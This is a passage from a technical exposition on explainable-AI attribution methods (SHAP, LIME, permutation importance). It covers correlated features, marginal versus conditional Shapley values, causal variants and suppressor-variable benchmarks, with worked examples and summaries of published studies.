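Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as a conditional expectation, the model's average output among inputs that share the known values. If the only known feature is 30 years of work experience, the average should run over people with 30 years of experience, most of whom are middle-aged or older. Computing this requires the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, which is seldom available. The paper therefore makes a substitution. Writing z for a random input and R for the features outside S, it is

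E[ f(z) | z_S ] ≈ E over z_R of f(z)

The left side draws the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones, while the right side draws them from their overall distribution. The average on the right for someone with 30 years of experience therefore also includes the ages of 20-year-olds. The paper's note beside this line is "assume feature independence", which makes the two sides equal.

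Lundberg and Lee call independence an optional assumption. If the model is also assumed to be linear, which is optional too, each unknown feature can be replaced by its mean. But step 3 of Kernel SHAP always assumes independence, because it uses the same background rows whatever the known values are. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) also describes this marginal sampling as Kernel SHAP's default. Researchers disagree about whether marginal sampling is an error or the better way to describe a model.

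Step 3 preserves some of the correlation because all the unknown values in an artificial row come from the same background row. They fit one another, though they may not fit the known values. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a variant that draws every unknown feature separately, as tabular LIME does for all features. This variant produces impossible combinations more often, although the analysts in the paper's study rated it the clearest.

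### SHAP values of a linear model

For a linear model, the marginal version of v(S) is easy to write down. Known features contribute their actual values and unknown ones their means:

v(S) = b + (sum of wᵢxᵢ for i in S) + (sum of wᵢE[xᵢ] for i not in S)

Adding feature j to the coalition replaces wⱼE[xⱼ] with wⱼxⱼ, so v changes by wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]) whichever features are already known. The average over all orders is therefore the same number:

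φⱼ = wⱼ (xⱼ − E[xⱼ])

The constant φ₀ is the average prediction, b plus the sum of all the wᵢE[xᵢ], as Aas and colleagues state. Lundberg and Lee give φ₀ = b, which is correct only when that sum is zero, for instance when every feature has a mean of zero. Both papers assume independent features when deriving the attributions, but with marginal sampling the formula also holds for correlated features, because the derivation uses only their means.

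In the heartbeat example, the model is x₁ − x₂, where x₁ records the brain signal plus the heartbeat and x₂ records only the heartbeat. Suppose both sensors have a mean of zero, and at some moment there is no brain signal and the heartbeat reading is 2. The model outputs 0, which is also its average prediction, but the SHAP values are 2 for x₁ and −2 for x₂. These values correctly describe the model's arithmetic, but they are no better a guide to the brain signal than the weights were.

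By the formula, the SHAP values of two identical columns divide the credit exactly as the fitted weights do. The columns share it equally after ridge regression, but one may get all of it after the lasso. Salih (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Multicollinearity*, gives a common but different account, that if two collinear features both correlate with the outcome, only one gets a high SHAP score because the other does not improve the model's performance. This is wrong because Kernel SHAP neither measures performance nor refits the model.

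### Rows that no worker could have

In the scikit-learn wage data, experience is in effect age minus years of schooling minus six. Suppose Kernel SHAP explains the wage prediction for a 50-year-old and one of the background rows belongs to a 20-year-old:

| Row | Age | Schooling | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person under study | 50 | 14 | 30 |
| Background row | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| Artificial row, only experience known | 20 | 12 | 30 |
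| Artificial row, only age known | 50 | 12 | 2 |

The third row describes a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Three features give six coalitions that contain some of the features but not all. With this background row, all six resulting rows break the rule that links age, schooling and experience, though some break it by only two years. Kernel SHAP still runs the model on all six rows and uses the outputs to estimate v(S).

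Permutation importance creates the same kind of row when it assigns one worker's experience to another. Hooker and Mentch's *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

### Flexible models far from the data

Hooker and Mentch simulated data to test how this affects importance scores. The data had ten features between 0 and 1, and the target was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. Features x₁ to x₅ each had a true weight of 1, and x₉ had a weight of 1.2. The features were independent except for x₁ and x₂, whose correlation the researchers varied. They trained random forests (which average the predictions of many decision trees), small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 examples at a time.

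When x₁ and x₂ were independent, permutation importance ranked the features in the same order for all three kinds of model. At a correlation of 0.9, it ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉, for the forests and the networks, but it kept the correct order for the linear models. In a variant where x₁ and x₂ had smaller weights than x₃ to x₅, small samples made them look more important than those three. Larger samples removed this effect when the correlation was weak and reduced it when it was strong.

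A simpler simulation suggests why. The target was x₁ plus noise, x₂ had no effect on it, and the two features again had a correlation of 0.9. The training points lay along a diagonal band, leaving almost none in the two corners where one feature was high and the other low. Shuffling x₂ moved many test points into these corners.

A decision tree divides the square into boxes and predicts the average target of the training points in each box. A box that covers an empty corner has to extend to the diagonal band to include any points. Depending on the tree's splits, those points may have high values of both features or low values of both. So moving a point into the corner by changing only x₂ can change its prediction a lot, which makes x₂ appear important. The forest's predictions were close to correct near the band and depended on both features outside it.

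This doesn't fully explain the ten-feature result, where x₁ and x₂ affected the target and both looked too important. Hooker and Mentch add that two strongly correlated features with similar effects produce a stronger combined trend, so the trees split on them more often and follow that trend more closely.

A hundred neural networks trained on data of this kind gave similar outputs near the band but increasingly different ones away from it. They could all be accurate on real examples and still disagree about the 20-year-old with 30 years of experience. These simulations used one type of rule and very high correlations, so they show how the error arises but not how large it is in typical data. The mechanism applies equally to SHAP, because step 3 of Kernel SHAP uses outputs from the same empty regions.

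Hooker and Mentch exempt LIME because they say it examines the model only close to real data. This describes the general idea of LIME better than it describes the default tabular version, which draws values from every bin and gives even the most distant points about half the weight of the nearest.

### Why linear models escape this fault

A linear model's output changes by wⱼ for each unit of xⱼ, in empty regions as much as in crowded ones. An impossible row therefore adds nothing arbitrary to the scores. Hooker and Mentch prove that for a least-squares model, shuffling feature j raises the mean squared error on the training data by an average of

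2 wⱼ² Var(xⱼ)

This formula does not include correlations between features. For standardised features, the rise is twice the squared weight, so permutation importance ranks them by the size of their weights. Mean absolute SHAP values give the same ranking if the features' distributions have the same shape, because each value equals |wⱼ| times the average distance of xⱼ from its mean.

So the methods agree with one another on a linear model, but this does not make them right about the target. In the three-sensor example, x₁ and x₃ record the signal, the distractor and some noise of their own, while x₂ records only the distractor. With bell-shaped variables, the scores are:

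| Score | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the signal | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |
| LIME coefficient, without binning | 0.58 | −0.67 | 0.58 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Permutation importance | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

All three methods rank the sensor with no signal as most important. For a linear model, all three depend only on the same weights and the spread of each feature, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

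When collinearity leaves a linear model's weights undetermined by the data, its output on impossible rows can also be arbitrary. For example, c × (age − schooling − experience − 6) can be added to any linear wage model, for any number c. The term is zero for every worker who fits the rule, so the predictions on the data stay the same. But the prediction for the 20-year-old with 12 years of schooling and 30 of experience changes by −28c, and the weights, LIME values and SHAP values change too.

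### Software defaults and options for dependent features

Patel reports that the lime package still bins continuous features into quartiles by default, and that lime and shap both ignore dependence between features by default. If users declare which columns hold categories, such as occupation, lime draws each category at its frequency in the training data. Without that declaration, a table with one yes-or-no column per occupation can produce artificial people with two occupations or none. But lime draws even declared categories independently of the other features, so the samples can still include a 20-year-old retired judge. Kernel SHAP's default settings include a feature-selection step that can set attributions to exactly zero, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignores the feature.

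For SHAP, the main alternative is to estimate how the unknown features are distributed given the known ones, and sample from that distribution. The R package shapr, by Aas and colleagues, offers several ways to do this, including one that assumes all the features follow a joint bell-shaped distribution and another that gives more weight to training rows that resemble the input in the known features. Salih describes a later addition to shapr that uses decision trees and can handle categories as well as numbers. Aas and colleagues also suggest reporting one summed SHAP value for each group of strongly dependent features. They say that Tree SHAP, a faster method for models built from decision trees, accounts for some of the dependence but not all of it.

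Fewer methods for handling collinearity in explanations are available for LIME than for SHAP. Salih searched three databases in April 2024 and found seven papers with such methods. Four of the methods modify SHAP and three can be used with other techniques, but none was made specifically for LIME.

For permutation importance, Hooker and Mentch recommend drawing new values of a feature from its distribution given the others, or refitting the model after removing or shuffling the feature. They show that, for a linear model, these options all give approximately the same score, which is proportional to w²(1 − R²) for standardised features. This is the added predictive value from the previous section, so these options also change what the score measures. In the three-sensor example, x₂ would still correctly come first, because removing it reduces the share of the signal's variance explained by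 27 percentage points, compared with 17 for either of the others. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose further methods that restrict which combinations of values the model processes, and report that these reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

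## Shapley values with correlated inputs: the marginal and the conditional version

Kernel SHAP fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones, although Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditioning on the known features. When features are correlated, the two approaches give different attributions, and researchers disagree about which to use.

### The two definitions

Write x_S for the values of the known features and X_R for the remaining features, treated as random. The two versions of the value function v are

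marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The distribution of X_R depends on the known values only in the conditional version. The rest of the Shapley formula is the same for both versions. Many papers call the marginal version interventional and the conditional version observational.

The marginal version still keeps the unknown features correlated with one another, as *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example where this matters. Two features are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the model multiplies them. The model's average output is 0.5 if the background rows stay whole, but 0.25 if each column is sampled separately. For the input (1, 1), the attributions therefore add up to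 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Take the model f = x₁, which ignores x₂. Let both features be standard normal (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) with correlation ρ. The best guess of x₁ from x₂ alone is then ρx₂, which gives these values of v:

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
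| x₂ | 0 | ρx₂ |
| Both | x₁ | x₁ |

In the marginal column, learning x₂ never changes v, so the attributions are x₁ for the first feature and 0 for the second. In the conditional column they are

φ₁ = ½(x₁ − 0) + ½(x₁ − ρx₂) = x₁ − ρx₂/2

φ₂ = ½(ρx₂ − 0) + ½(x₁ − x₁) = ρx₂/2

At x₁ = x₂ = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the marginal values are 1 and 0, and the conditional values are 0.6 and 0.4.

Conditional values measure how someone's expectation of the output changes as they learn the features. Suppose x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2. The output is 0, which is the average, yet the conditional values are −0.8 for x₁ and 0.8 for x₂. Someone who learns x₂ first expects an output of 1.6, then lowers that to 0 on learning x₁.

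### Duplicated columns

At ρ = 1 the two columns are identical. The conditional values are then x₁/2 each, while the marginal values are still x₁ and 0. The Shapley formula didn't pick x₁ over its duplicate: the fitted model did, by putting all the weight on it. Any model of the form

f = cx₁ + (1 − c)x₂

makes the same predictions on every input that can occur, and its marginal values are cx₁ and (1 − c)x₂.

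The conditional values split the credit equally between the two columns for every c, because they depend only on the model's output where the columns agree. They are therefore the same for equivalent models, but they cannot show which column a model uses. An engineer would need to know this if one of two duplicate sensors failed.

The stability doesn't extend to near copies. For any ρ between 0 and 1, conditional SHAP gives the larger value on average to x₁ when the model is f = x₁ and to x₂ when it is f = x₂, so it doesn't prevent ranking flips.

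### Both versions credit a suppressor

In the heartbeat example, f = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. If the signal s and the distractor d are independent standard normals, the marginal Shapley values are x₁ and −x₂.

For the conditional version, half the variance of x₁ comes from the signal, so the best guess of the output from x₁ alone is x₁/2. The distractor by itself gives no information about the output, so the best guess from x₂ alone is 0. Therefore

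φ₁ = ½(x₁/2) + ½(x₁ − x₂) = ¾x₁ − ½x₂

φ₂ = ½(0) + ½(x₁ − x₂ − x₁/2) = ¼x₁ − ½x₂

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the marginal values are 1 for both inputs, and the conditional values are 1.25 for x₁ and 0.75 for x₂. Both versions credit x₂, although it has no relation to the signal. The conditional version does so because learning x₂ improves the guess of the output once x₁ is known.

Conditioning reduces the suppressor's score here. Averaged over many inputs, the absolute value for x₂ is 71% of that for x₁ in the marginal version and 45% in the conditional one. In the earlier three-sensor example, the signal-free sensor x₂ had the largest mean absolute marginal value. The corresponding conditional values are 0.36, 0.24 and 0.36, which puts x₂ last. But its score is still two-thirds of the others', so it would still be wrong to take a clearly non-zero value as evidence that a sensor is related to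 the signal.

Even the conditional version measures only what the features reveal about the prediction, which may be a poor guide to the outcome.

### The case for respecting dependence

Aas and colleagues support the conditional version partly because v(S) should represent what can be inferred about the prediction from the known features. The conditional expectation is the guess from those features that minimises the squared error.

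Another argument starts from the axioms that make the Shapley value unique. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) interpret the symmetry axiom as requiring equal credit for features that are equally informative about the model's prediction. Two duplicate columns are equally informative even if the model uses just one of them, and only the conditional version always gives them equal credit.

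The third argument is that marginal values require running the model on impossible inputs, which lie outside the data distribution. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, credit this objection to Frye and colleagues. The conditional version avoids such inputs if the analyst knows or can accurately estimate how the features depend on one another.

Aas and colleagues also report simulations with linear and nonlinear models in which their method came closer than Kernel SHAP to the true Shapley values, which they define by the conditional formula. The simulations are therefore evidence that the method estimates conditional values well, but not that conditional values are the right ones to use.

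### The objection from unused features

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that a feature the model never uses should get zero attribution, a requirement they call Dummy. They trained a lasso model on data from 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional method gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. They warn that an auditor might wrongly conclude that a model is sensitive to a feature its developers deliberately excluded.

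Shapley's original axioms give zero to a player who contributes nothing to the value function v. The conditional version can satisfy this requirement and still give a non-zero value to a feature that the model f ignores. In the example with f = x₁, x₂ can receive a non-zero value because learning x₂ changes the conditional v.

Conditional values can also move in the opposite direction from the model's output. In another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model is 100x + y, and the inputs (x, y) are (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. At x = 1, raising y from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1, but y's attribution drops from about 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because y = 0 guarantees x = 1, and hence a high output, while y = 1 leaves x uncertain.

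They also say that conditional values violate linearity, the requirement that the attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of the two models' attributions. This objection is weaker because their example explains each separate model with one feature and the combined model with two. If the list of features stays the same, conditional values satisfy linearity, because conditional expectations are linear.

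Chen and colleagues think that crediting unused features may be useful. They fitted a linear model to health survey data on 25,535 people, predicting death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index, which the model did not use, to the list of features to explain, it received credit under the conditional version and the other features' share fell. The same effect could reveal that a model relies on proxies for an excluded sensitive feature, though they note that simple correlations can reveal this too.

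An auditor cannot tell from a conditional value alone whether a model uses a column directly or through a proxy. Computing both versions helps. If a column's marginal value is zero on every input but its conditional values are sizeable, the model probably ignores the column but produces output that is related to it.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) instead proposes changing the axiom so that a feature must get zero only if neither the model's output nor the density of the data (how common a combination of values is) depends on it. In the example with f = x₁, the density depends on x₂, so x₂ may get credit. The paper's method meets this requirement, but its attributions add up to a difference in output multiplied by density. Many users want an explanation in the prediction's own units, which these attributions no longer provide.

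### The marginal version as an intervention

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the most important reply to the claim that marginal SHAP wrongly assumes independence. They distinguish a feature in the world from the model input that records it. For example, typing a larger floor area into the program doesn't change the number of rooms.

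Suppose an experimenter sets the inputs in S to chosen values and leaves the others as they would naturally occur. The average output is then

E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

where "do" is the standard notation for setting a variable rather than observing it. The right side is the marginal value function. The equation holds exactly, however strongly the features correlate, because changing one input to a program has no effect on the others. The only causal knowledge it requires is that the inputs determine the output.

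On this reading, Lundberg and Lee needed to assume independent features only because they treated the marginal average as an approximation to the conditional one. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal average is the right quantity, so they consider it a mistake to try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional distribution, as Aas and colleagues do.

The argument holds if the question is how the model responds to its inputs. It also explains why the unused feature gets zero, since changing x₂ never changes the output, x₁. But off-distribution points can still be a problem, because marginal SHAP includes a flexible model's arbitrary outputs there. Including them is correct for describing the function, but the result may have little to do with how the model handles real people.

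Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, 1,000 times per setting. In some they simulated bell-shaped data with three or ten features. In another they repeatedly drew four features from a dataset of smartphone motion recordings and used three of them in a linear model to predict the fourth. The marginal values had much smaller errors than the conditional ones, but Janzing and colleagues measured error against the weight times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the marginal formula. Both they and Aas and colleagues treated one side's definition as the right answer, so their experiments cannot settle the dispute.

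Practitioners haven't settled on one version either. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) reports that recent releases of Tree SHAP use the marginal version by default, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. They describe marginal values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data". They test this argument in two cases.

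The first is a logistic regression trained to predict default on loans from the company LendingClub. For each applicant, the features were ranked by Shapley value, and up to ten were then changed to their averages, one at a time in that order. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. For a logistic regression this follows from algebra, because setting a feature to its average lowers the log odds by exactly that feature's marginal value. The test confirms that marginal values predict the effect of editing an input, but it doesn't show that a real applicant could change one feature without changing others.

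The second case is a search for genes that affect a drug's success. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes plus noise. They then fitted a lasso model. Ranking genes by conditional values identified more of the 40 genes at every position in the ranking than using marginal values did, and both did better than a random order. The lasso had picked single genes out of correlated groups, and the conditional version split the credit between those genes and the ones the lasso had left out.

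When an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated features, replaced the lasso, marginal values also spread the credit. The gene test is the better evidence of the two because its right answer doesn't depend on either Shapley formula. But it covers only one dataset, and its simulated response was a simple sum. Spreading credit can also promote genes that merely correlate with the relevant ones.

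Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, doubt that either version gives people what they need. They argue that the mathematics has properties people may not expect of an explanation, and that Shapley values compare poorly with established accounts of what people want from one. They advise against using Shapley values except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

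Chen and colleagues reply that each version is meaningful in the right setting. But their loan test used hypothetical applicants, so it doesn't show whether real applicants would understand the numbers. A rejected applicant usually wants to know what to change. Shapley values divide the gap between one prediction and the average among the features, which answers that question indirectly at best.

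Sundararajan and Najmi's alternative, Baseline Shapley, fits that need better. It fills in unknown features from a single reference input that the analyst chooses. If the reference has the same age as the applicant, age gets an attribution of zero, and the attributions cover only things the applicant could change. Averaging the results over references drawn from the data gives the marginal version. The drawback of Baseline Shapley is that there may be no obvious choice of reference.

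### Causal Shapley values

If an applicant earns more, their savings may grow as well. The marginal version ignores such knock-on effects, and the conditional version includes every correlation, whether or not it is causal. Heskes and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a third value function,

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

in which "do" means changing the features in the world, so that their effects on other features count too. Janzing and colleagues use the same formula, but for them "do" means changing only the program's inputs.

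Frye and colleagues use causal knowledge in another way. Their asymmetric Shapley values keep the conditional value function but average only over the feature orderings in which known causes come before their effects. The method is called asymmetric because it gives up the symmetry axiom.

For the model f = x₁ at x₁ = x₂ = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the attributions are:

| Version | Assumed cause of the correlation | x₁ | x₂ |
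|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | None needed | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | None needed | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Causal | x₁ affects x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Causal | x₂ affects x₁ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Causal | A third variable affects both | 1 | 0 |
| Asymmetric | x₁ affects x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Asymmetric | x₂ affects x₁ | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The model and the data are the same in every row, but the credit for the unused feature ranges from 0 to 0.8. If x₂ affects x₁, changing x₂ in the world changes the prediction, so some credit is reasonable. But with two normally distributed features, no amount of data can show which one affects the other. The analyst has to specify the direction, and a wrong causal diagram gives wrong attributions.

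Causal Shapley values also give the suppressor a nonzero value. In the heartbeat example, changing the reading x₂ doesn't change the reading x₁, so the causal values equal the marginal ones and both sensors get 1.

### Estimating the conditional distributions

Conditional values are much harder to compute than marginal ones, because each coalition needs its own conditional distribution. Ten features require 1,022 distributions, and 20 features require more than a million. Sampling coalitions reduces the number, but the analyst still has to estimate a distribution for each sampled coalition.

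The conditional version can be estimated by averaging the model's output over training rows that match the known values, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that this fails with continuous features, which rarely match exactly. If each of an input's values is unique in the data, only the input itself matches. The first feature in any order then gets the entire gap between the prediction and the average, and averaging over all orders gives every feature the same attribution. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data made all ten attributions identical. Accepting rows within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations avoided this, but the two settings gave different attributions, and there was no clear reason to prefer either.

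Assumptions about the data make conditional Shapley values easier to compute. If the model is linear and the features are jointly normal, Chen and colleagues can do most of the computation once and then explain any number of predictions with little extra work. That one-time computation doubles with each added feature. For more general data, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses large models pretrained on many tables. Errors in the chosen estimator carry over into the attributions.

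### Confidence intervals for conditional importance

Gnasso offers a way to measure some of that uncertainty, for the importance of a feature over a whole dataset. The method builds on SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula to a model's error rather than to a single prediction. The value of a coalition is

V(S) = −E[ (f(X) − v(S; X))² ]

where v(S; X) is the conditional expectation of the output given the known features. The resulting scores add up to the variance of the model's output.

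One of Gnasso's simulations extends the first worked example. The model is f = 2x₁ + x₃, where x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.8 and x₃ is independent of both. Learning x₂ before x₁ explains 4 × 0.8² = 2.56 of the variance, and learning it afterwards explains nothing, so its conditional score is the average, 1.28. The conditional scores for x₁ and x₃ are 2.72 and 1. The marginal scores are 4 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and 1 for x₃.

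Gnasso generated 60 datasets of 500 examples each and computed 95% confidence intervals for both versions. The conditional interval for x₂ excluded zero in all 60 datasets, but the marginal interval did in only 5%. Both versions therefore reliably detected what they were designed to measure.

The conditional intervals were too narrow for the correlated features. They contained the true score in 77% of datasets for x₁ and 70% for x₂, instead of the intended 95%. With 60 datasets, these percentages are uncertain by about six points, much less than the shortfall. In a separate simulation with independent features, coverage was between 91% and 96%. At a correlation of 0.9, it was 73% and 68% for the correlated pair, and larger samples did not correct the shortfall. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends one combined score for the whole group, or standard errors from resampled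 data.

Gnasso also applied the method to real data on concrete strength and California house prices. In both datasets, all eight features were statistically significant. This doesn't establish that either model used all eight, because a feature can get a positive conditional score just by correlating with one the model uses.

### Columns linked by known rules

Some inputs are related by an exact rule, so their dependence doesn't have to be estimated as a probability distribution. Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, consider a loan model whose inputs include an applicant's age and life stage (young, middle or older), where age determines life stage. To explain the rejection of a 35-year-old, Kernel SHAP can fill in the life stage of a 63-year-old, which creates a 35-year-old in the "older" group. In their example, Kernel SHAP ranks life stage first, with a value of 0.23. RelShap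 allows only combinations that obey the rule, and it ranks age first and gives life stage a value of zero.

RelShap collects such rules from the structure of the database, the query that produced the table, and the table itself. By default it looks for one or two columns that determine another, as age and schooling determine experience in the wage data. The rules can also save time. Knowing the age is equivalent to knowing both the age and the life stage, so one calculation covers both coalitions.

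Lee and colleagues tested RelShap on an artificial model that normally depends only on whether age exceeds 50. The model adds a life-stage term when age and life stage contradict each other, which never happens for real applicants. Kernel SHAP broke the rule that the two must agree in 31.8% of coalitions, and it ranked life stage first more often as the researchers increased the term. Conditional SHAP broke the rule in 4.8% of coalitions, and a method that keeps inputs close to the data broke it in 5.1%. RelShap never broke it and always ranked age first.

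The 4.8% comes from estimation error, since the exact conditional distribution gives impossible combinations a probability of zero. The test also assumes that behaviour on impossible inputs shouldn't count. On Janzing's reading it should, because changing the life-stage input changes the artificial model's output. RelShap's answer is more useful for checking how a model treats real applicants, but it removes a clue, present in Kernel SHAP's answer, to hidden behaviour that a corrupted or malicious input could trigger.

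Across nine datasets, the usual methods broke at least one rule in roughly two-thirds or more of the coalitions, and enforcing the rules often changed the ranking by more than random variation would. Real data have no known right answer, and the researchers did not test whether people found the new explanations more helpful. A rule that holds only by chance in a small table would also distort the results. RelShap doesn't by itself handle ordinary correlation, such as between floor area and number of rooms. Where no rule applies, it defaults to marginal sampling.

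## Simulations with inputs known to be unrelated to the target

An experimenter can simulate data in which some inputs are unrelated to the target, then check which methods still assign them importance. These tests need a criterion for importance, because whether such a score is a mistake depends on what it is supposed to mean.

### The association criterion

In 2022, Wilming and colleagues proposed that a feature may count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. An attribution method meets this criterion if it gives clearly non-zero scores only to such features. Haufe and colleagues call this the statistical association property and describe it as necessary but not sufficient. A method that scored every feature zero would satisfy it, and so would one that ranked the associated features in the wrong order.

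Wilming and colleagues argue for the criterion because they think people who learn that a feature is important usually assume it is related to the target. They worry that a pathologist looking at an importance map of a tissue image might recognise familiar structures and ignore unfamiliar ones. If the map also highlights tissue unrelated to the disease, it could reinforce false beliefs.

### A benchmark with 64 pixels

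The 2022 benchmark consists of 8 × 8 pixel images, each belonging to one of two classes. Like the 64-channel simulation from 2013, it combines a signal with a distractor and has a corner that contains only the distractor. The pixels in that corner are suppressor variables.

For each noise level, Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images and trained linear classifiers on them. They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well each method separated the signal pixels from the rest. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other pixel, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

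LIME and permutation importance levelled off near 0.6, only slightly better than guessing. SHAP did moderately well, and activation patterns came close to 1. The researchers ran SHAP with an option that accounts for correlations between features, so we can infer little from its result about the more common version, which assumes independence.

It is unsurprising that activation patterns do well, because a least-squares pattern measures association with the target, and the benchmark defines the right answer by that same association. The benchmark is good evidence that LIME and permutation importance cannot replace a test of association, but not that they misdescribe the classifier.

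### Exact scores in a two-feature model

Wilming and colleagues followed the benchmark in 2023 with a model small enough to solve by algebra. The class y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the two features are

x₁ = y + η₁

x₂ = η₂

where η₁ and η₂ are bell-shaped noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best classifier computes

f = αx₁ − α(c s₁/s₂)x₂

and predicts class 1 if f is positive. The constant α scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1.

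For permutation importance, Wilming and colleagues use the rise in the average squared difference between y and f. Shuffling x₂ leaves the relation between f and the class intact, but the noise in x₁ no longer cancels, which adds 2α²c²s₁² to the error. Shuffling x₁ has the same effect on the noise and also destroys the information about the class, which adds another 2α. The scores are therefore

x₁: 2α + 2α²c²s₁²

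x₂: 2α²c²s₁²

With the paper's illustrative values of s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, α is about 0.703, and the scores are 1.41 + 0.51 ≈ 1.91 for the informative feature and 0.51 for the suppressor. The ranking is correct, but the suppressor scores more than a quarter as high as the only feature related to the class.

The score reflects a real contribution from x₂ to the classifier's accuracy. With these values, the classifier gets 3% of examples wrong. Shuffling x₂ raises this to 19%, and a classifier trained on x₁ alone would get 13% wrong.

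Many other methods also give the suppressor a non-zero score:

- LIME and marginal SHAP follow the weights, which are 0.70 for x₁ and −0.71 for x₂.
- Pixel flipping, which removes a feature and measures the loss of accuracy, gives 1.02 and 0.25 if removal means setting a weight to zero.
- Integrated gradients add up the model's slope along a path from a reference input to the actual one. For a linear model, this again depends on the weights.
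- A counterfactual explanation looks for the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision. Here that change alters x₂ slightly more than x₁.

Wilming and colleagues also compare two ways of plotting the output against one feature. A partial dependence plot sets x₂ to a chosen value and averages the output over the full distribution of x₁, so it slopes downwards by 0.71 per unit of x₂. An M-plot averages the output over only the examples that have that value of x₂. It is flat because x₁ changes along with x₂ in the data and their contributions cancel. For the same reason, the suppressor scores zero on the activation pattern and on FIRM (feature importance ranking measure), which measures how much the M-plot varies.

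The paper attributes these zeros to the methods' use of correlations in the training data. This can't be the whole explanation, because conditional SHAP also uses those correlations and still assigns importance to the suppressor. The methods that give zero all evaluate x₂ by itself.

The Shapley value of the suppressor x₂, when based on R² (the share of the target's variance that a model explains), depends on how it is calculated. If the analyst refits the model for every set of features, adding x₂ to x₁ raises R² from 0.56 to 0.78, and the Shapley value of x₂ is half that gain, or 0.11. Wilming and colleagues get a negative value because they fix the overall size of the weights instead of fitting them by least squares. They also consider a shortcut that avoids refitting by multiplying each feature's weight in the full model by that feature's correlation with the target. This gives x₂ a value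 of zero because it is uncorrelated with the target.

Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that real suppressors are seldom completely unrelated to the target, and that if x₂ contained a little of the signal, its correct score would be unclear. They also acknowledge that the model has no interactions between features, although most attribution methods are meant for models that have them.

### Signals added to real brain recordings

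The two-feature model proves that false positives can happen, but not that they are common. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) suspected that earlier examples had exaggerated the problem by using weak signals and strong noise. They tested this with noise from a real brain.

They started with five minutes of recordings from electrodes implanted in a resting patient with epilepsy, using the 38 usable channels. They divided the recordings into trials and randomly labelled each trial A or B, as if the patient had seen two kinds of picture. They then added an artificial signal to between 2 and 38 channels in the A trials, at signal-to-noise ratios from 1 to 8.

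The researchers trained two kinds of linear classifier to distinguish A trials from B trials. One was a support vector machine, which maximizes the gap between the classes. The other used sparse multiple kernel learning, which can leave out whole channels. The researchers ranked the channels by their contribution to each classifier and counted a channel without added signal as a false positive if it ranked high.

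Both classifiers produced false positives when the signal was weak but not when it was strong. Channels without signal seldom reached the top ten, and the sparse method made fewer mistakes. Averaging each channel's absolute weights over time also helped, raising the support vector machine's average match with the added signal from 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

A separate test of each channel's association with the labels also gave false positives when the signal-to-noise ratio was above 4. The researchers corrected for testing many channels by limiting the share of findings that were false, which allows more false positives when there are many true ones. So even a direct test of the association criterion makes mistakes with limited data.

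Several differences could explain why these results look better than those of Wilming and colleagues:

- **Signal strength.** In the two-feature model, the ratio of the weights doesn't depend on how strong the signal is. A support vector machine behaves differently. Once the signal is much larger than the noise, the widest gap between the classes runs almost exactly along the signal, so there is little to gain from cancelling noise.
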